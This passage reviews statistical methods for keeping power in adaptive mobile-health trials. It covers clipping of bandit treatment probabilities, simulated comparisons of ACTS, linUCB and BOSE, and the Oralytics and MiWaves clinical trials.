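The walking study is also a weak test of personalisation. Its users all respond the same way and a suggestion never reduces their walking, so the best policy is to send everybody a suggestion every day. The algorithms only had to learn that suggestions help, not who benefits or when.

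### Two harder environments

Yao and colleagues also used two benchmark environments in which the better action depends on the context. The first draws contexts at random, so that an intervention helps in about half of them and harms in the rest. The second adds an adversary that lowers the baseline whenever the intervention would have helped, which hides the benefit. Both again had 20 users and 90 decisions per user.

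Without limits, the power of ACTS was 0.594 in the random environment and 0.241 in the adversarial one. Clipping raised it to 0.861 and 0.836, and ACTS kept about three-quarters of its gain over the fair coin in the first environment and two-thirds in the second. Clipped linUCB earned the highest reward of the three clipped algorithms in both environments, with a power of 0.79, although it lost about half of its gain to clipping. Because linUCB chooses its action deterministically, clipping always sets its treatment probability to one of the limits, where power should be exactly 80%. ACTS sometimes uses probabilities between the limits, so its power is higher than 80%.

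BOSE again had the lowest reward of the three, even against the adversary. In the experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, it had clearly outperformed the other algorithms when the baseline was misleading. Its caution may reduce reward too much in a study with only 90 decisions per user.

The choice of wrapper made little difference in the walking study. For ACTS, the total reward was 8.206 with dropping, 8.204 with clipping and 8.185 with flipping. But in the random environment, ACTS gained only half as much over the fair coin with flipping as with clipping, and its power rose to 0.892, well above what the study needed. This over-exploration would be expected from a method that pulls every probability towards 50%. With linUCB in the adversarial environment, though, flipping earned slightly more than clipping. Dropping did about as well as clipping overall, so a team whose algorithm has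 no proof for clipping loses little by using dropping instead.

### Extensions the paper proposes

Some apps have several kinds of message to choose from. Yao and colleagues suggest calculating separate limits for each action and then, at every decision, finding the probabilities that maximise expected reward within those limits. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so each extra action reduces the probability available for the best one. With three actions and a minimum of 0.2 for each, the best action can have a probability of at most 0.6. A solution exists only if the study has enough users and decisions.

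Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, developed a version of this that takes the algorithm's probabilities and finds the closest set within the limits. They also extended the bound of Theorem 4 to several actions and multiplied its second term by the difference between the highest and lowest possible expected reward, which Yao and colleagues had set at 1.

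Another extension is to Markov decision processes, in which an action changes the situation the algorithm faces next. In a diabetes app, for example, what a patient eats now affects their glucose level an hour later. The power calculation already allows for this, because the features of the effect model can depend on the user's whole history. Yao and colleagues prove a regret result only for action flipping, and it requires the algorithm's guarantee to hold even when the app sometimes reverses its actions. Data dropping would be harder to justify, because it would remove steps from the sequence the algorithm is trying to learn.

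If researchers plan several analyses, they can calculate the limits for each and use the narrowest. Every analysis then has the required power, but the chance that all of them succeed is lower. With two analyses at 80% power each, that chance could be as low as 60%.

Finally, the limits could change during the study. Yao and colleagues keep them fixed, but expect that adaptive limits might allow stronger regret bounds and leave them for future work. Clipped BOSE finished with a power of 0.901 when the study needed only 0.80, so the later decisions could have used wider limits. Li and colleagues suggest tracking the variance of the estimated effect during the study and lowering the minimum probability once the variance is small enough, but they also leave this for future work.

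## How later trials and methods have used and changed the approach

Yao and colleagues tested their limits on treatment probabilities only in simulators. The idea has since been used with patients in Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Two of the 2021 paper's authors, Susan Murphy and Finale Doshi-Velez, helped develop the app.

### Oralytics

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. As Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, everyone received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, before each person's usual brushing time, a learning algorithm decided whether the app should send a prompt. The outcome was the number of seconds of brushing, up to 180, excluding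 time spent pressing too hard. It was zero at 48% of the decision times, so the data were very noisy. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 72.

Like ACTS, the algorithm was a Thompson sampler that centred its actions. It kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that they kept probabilities away from 0 and 1 so that the trial could answer scientific questions "with sufficient power", and they cite Yao and colleagues for this.

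The values chosen for the limits seem to be a matter of judgement. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list the limits among the decisions they fixed beforehand, using earlier data and expert knowledge. Their simulations compared several versions of the algorithm, but all used limits of 0.2 and 0.8, so the simulations didn't test other limits. An earlier design paper, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), left the choice to the scientific team and used 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations.

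Clipping was also standard practice in this group before 2021. Greenewald and colleagues had used probability limits of 0.2 and 0.8 with HeartSteps data in 2017. In *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), Liao, Greenewald, Klasnja and Murphy wrote that clipping allows analyses after the study and keeps the algorithm from locking into one policy. Oralytics adopted Yao and colleagues' reason for having limits but, as far as its papers show, did not use their calculation.

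The paper's formula can still be used for a rough check of the Oralytics design. The Oralytics team planned for 70 participants with 140 decisions each, and its experts expected effects of about 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations. For a constant effect of 0.1 and independent participants, limits of about 9% and 91% on the treatment probability would be enough for 80% power. The team chose limits of 20% and 80%, which would give about 98% power, so on these assumptions the algorithm could have personalised more. The extra power is probably worth having, though, because the team expected the effect to weaken over time and the participants were not independent, as they all shared one algorithm. With the team's limits, power would fall to 80% if the effect were only 0.07 standard deviations, or between four and five seconds of brushing.

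The planned main analysis estimates how much a prompt changes the brushing that follows, using the kind of effect that Boruvka and colleagues defined. This analysis was left for later in the 2024 report on the trial, and its results don't seem to have appeared yet.

### Software failures and the MiWaves trial

The statistician's regression needs the actual probability with which the app sent each prompt. This number is always right in a simulator, but in a trial it depends on several pieces of software. In Oralytics, the app could receive new instructions only when the participant opened it, so every morning the system drew up a schedule for all of the participant's remaining days. For decisions more than two weeks ahead, it set the probability of sending a prompt to 50%.

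It also tossed a fair coin if it couldn't construct a schedule from the algorithm's policy. This suits the analysis because the probability is known and a 50:50 split is the most informative one, but participants lose some personalisation while the fault lasts. The whole algorithm service went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. Their apps kept using the last schedule they had.

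Another fault caused more trouble for the statistical analysis. A controller program stopped waiting before it had received everyone's schedule and sent some participants a blank one. Those participants had no chance of getting a prompt, whatever probability the algorithm had recorded. The team fixed the controller the next business day and noted which people and decisions it affected, so that the analysis could allow for the fault.

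*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares this experience with MiWaves, a trial of an app to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. The trial enrolled 122 participants for 30 days each between March and May 2024. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send a participant a message, such as a suggestion for improving their mood or for an activity without cannabis. The algorithm was rewarded for engagement with the app and its messages, so it didn't directly learn which messages reduced cannabis use.

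MiWaves also kept its probabilities within fixed bounds, and its software checked them automatically, whereas the Oralytics staff checked theirs by hand. Neither trial's checks found a probability outside its bounds. On the first day of MiWaves, the staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's list was not updated, and one person received the decision meant for another. Checking the bounds can't catch this kind of fault, because both people's probabilities may be within them.

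### One algorithm for all participants

The Oralytics team considered giving each participant a separate copy of the algorithm, as in the 2021 paper, but decided against it. With noisy data from 140 decisions per person, a separate copy has little to learn from, and a single algorithm that pooled all participants' data did better in all twelve of the team's simulated settings. The benefit was small. When the team repeated the comparison in a simulator based on the finished trial, pooling averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing and separate copies averaged 69.4.

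Pooling complicates the standard errors. If the first participants happen to respond unusually well to prompts, the algorithm sends more prompts to everyone who joins later, so the later participants' data partly depend on chance results from the earlier ones. A formula that treats participants as independent ignores this and can make the estimate look more precise than it is. Kelly Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, derived a corrected standard error that includes the uncertainty passed on through the shared algorithm. The Oralytics team planned for this kind of analysis and updated its algorithm weekly rather than daily partly to make the standard errors easier to compute.

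The correction works only if the algorithm behaves in much the same way in each repetition of the study, and ordinary Thompson sampling may not. If prompts make no difference, its probability of sending one doesn't settle as data accumulate. The probability could end near 0.9 in one study and near 0.1 in an identical second study, and with pooling, it shifts for all participants together. The two studies would then measure the effect of a prompt on people with very different histories of prompting.

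Oralytics used a smoother rule. In the version that Trella and colleagues describe, the algorithm draws a possible effect $x$, in seconds of brushing, from its current beliefs and averages the following quantity over the draws:

$$\rho(x) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + 5e^{-0.515x}}.$$

(The paper's text prints 3 instead of 5, but only 5 gives its stated value of 0.3 for an effect of zero.) When the estimated benefit has no remaining uncertainty, the algorithm sends a prompt with probability 0.35 for a one-second benefit, 0.63 for five seconds and 0.78 for ten. Ordinary Thompson sampling would always send the prompt in all three cases. If the true effect is zero, the probability under the smooth rule approaches 0.3 in every repetition of the study. The drawback is that the app makes little use of small benefits, even when there is no uncertainty about them.

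*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024), by Zhang, Closser, Trella and Murphy, turned this into a formal requirement. It showed that common estimates can differ between repetitions of a trial, no matter how many people take part, but become reliable if the algorithm's policy converges to the same limit each time.

*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) showed that widely used algorithms, including linUCB, may also never converge if their model of rewards is wrong. It proposed algorithms that do converge in this case, and a method of analysis that weights the data by the randomisation probabilities. The original design of Yao and colleagues avoids this problem by giving each user a separate copy of the algorithm. The statistician averages over independent users, so the guarantee holds even if individual copies never converge, but it doesn't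 cover algorithms that pool data across users.

### Effects that wear off and recover

People get used to prompts, and a rest may restore their interest. An algorithm that sends many suggestions can therefore weaken the effect being measured, which reduces the study's power. Suppose that in the earlier example with 20 users, sending suggestions at the upper limit of 78% halves their effect. The squared effects then fall to a quarter of what the designers planned for, and power drops from 80% to about 29%.

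In their 2025 paper, Li, Mintz and colleagues started from an existing model in which each action has a hidden level of effectiveness that falls with use and recovers with rest. Their algorithm, ROGUE-TS, is a Thompson sampler that learns how these levels change for each person, and they proved that its regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions. They then clipped its probabilities to preserve power, with the same kind of trade-off as in the 2021 paper.

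In tests based on data from two micro-randomised trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, ROGUE-TS had lower regret than existing methods. Clipping kept power high without adding much regret. A team using the method has to assume a particular form of fading and recovery, and a wrong assumption could be as damaging as the missing feature was in the walking study.

Oralytics took a simpler approach because its team doubted that an algorithm could learn the full dynamics from such noisy data. It subtracted a penalty from the algorithm's reward whenever the app sent a prompt to someone who had recently received prompts more than about 80% of the time. For people who already brushed well, another penalty began at about 50%. These penalties affect only what the algorithm learns. The main analysis uses the brushing data without them, so the algorithm's reward can differ from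 the outcome being analysed. The upper limit of 0.8 on the probability of sending a prompt also prevents the algorithm from prompting anyone constantly.

### Letting the algorithm adapt freely

Researchers could also leave the algorithm unchanged during the study and correct the analysis afterwards. Hadad and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*. It starts by weighting each observation by one over the probability of the action taken, so that rare actions count as much as they would in a balanced study. Observations with tiny probabilities get very large weights, which makes the estimate erratic. The method therefore gives less influence to periods when this happens, and its confidence intervals are valid even if some probabilities shrink towards zero, provided they don't shrink too fast.

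This gives participants more of the benefit of personalisation. Designers also don't have to guess the size of an effect before measuring it, and risk setting limits that are tighter than necessary for the whole study.

A valid confidence interval can still be too wide to be useful. If the app almost never withheld a prompt, no correction can recover information about what happens without one. A study that sends prompts 95% of the time needs about five times as many participants as one that sends them half the time to reach the same precision.

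The simulated walking study illustrates the trade-off because its regression is already valid for adaptively collected data from separate users. Clipping doubled the power of ACTS there and reduced its gain over the fair coin by a little over a third. This is a strong case for limits in a study with 20 users, but the case would be much weaker in a large study. With about 345 users, the limits in the earlier example would be 1% and 99%, which would hardly restrict the algorithm.

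The two approaches also solve different problems, so a study can use both. Limits on the randomisation probabilities ensure that the data contain enough information to detect an effect, while corrected standard errors keep the analysis from overstating that information. Oralytics used both because its algorithm, which was shared across participants, made the correction necessary.

### Whether personalisation helps

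A study can find that prompts work on average without showing that the algorithm's choice of moments made a difference. Oralytics has no direct comparison because all participants had the same algorithm.

Trella and colleagues instead checked whether the algorithm had learned a real effect of the prompts. They considered 16 situations, defined by the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. For each situation, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, and compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial.

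For an evening prompt to someone who had been brushing poorly and had received few prompts, the estimate in the real trial rose well above the simulated ones. For a morning prompt to someone who brushed almost ideally, it fell well below them. A third situation had looked like successful learning, but the simulations without an effect produced much the same pattern, so a team that looked only at the algorithm's own estimates would have been misled. The comparison relies on plots, and one or two of the 16 situations could stand out by chance.

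A randomised follow-up is meant to test Oralytics against a control group. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 230 people and a planned run from January 2026 to September 2027. Both groups use the toothbrush and an app that records their brushing, but only one receives the personalised coaching. A difference between the groups would show that the coaching as a whole works. To find out how much of the difference comes from personalisation, the trial would need a third group that receives the same messages at random times.
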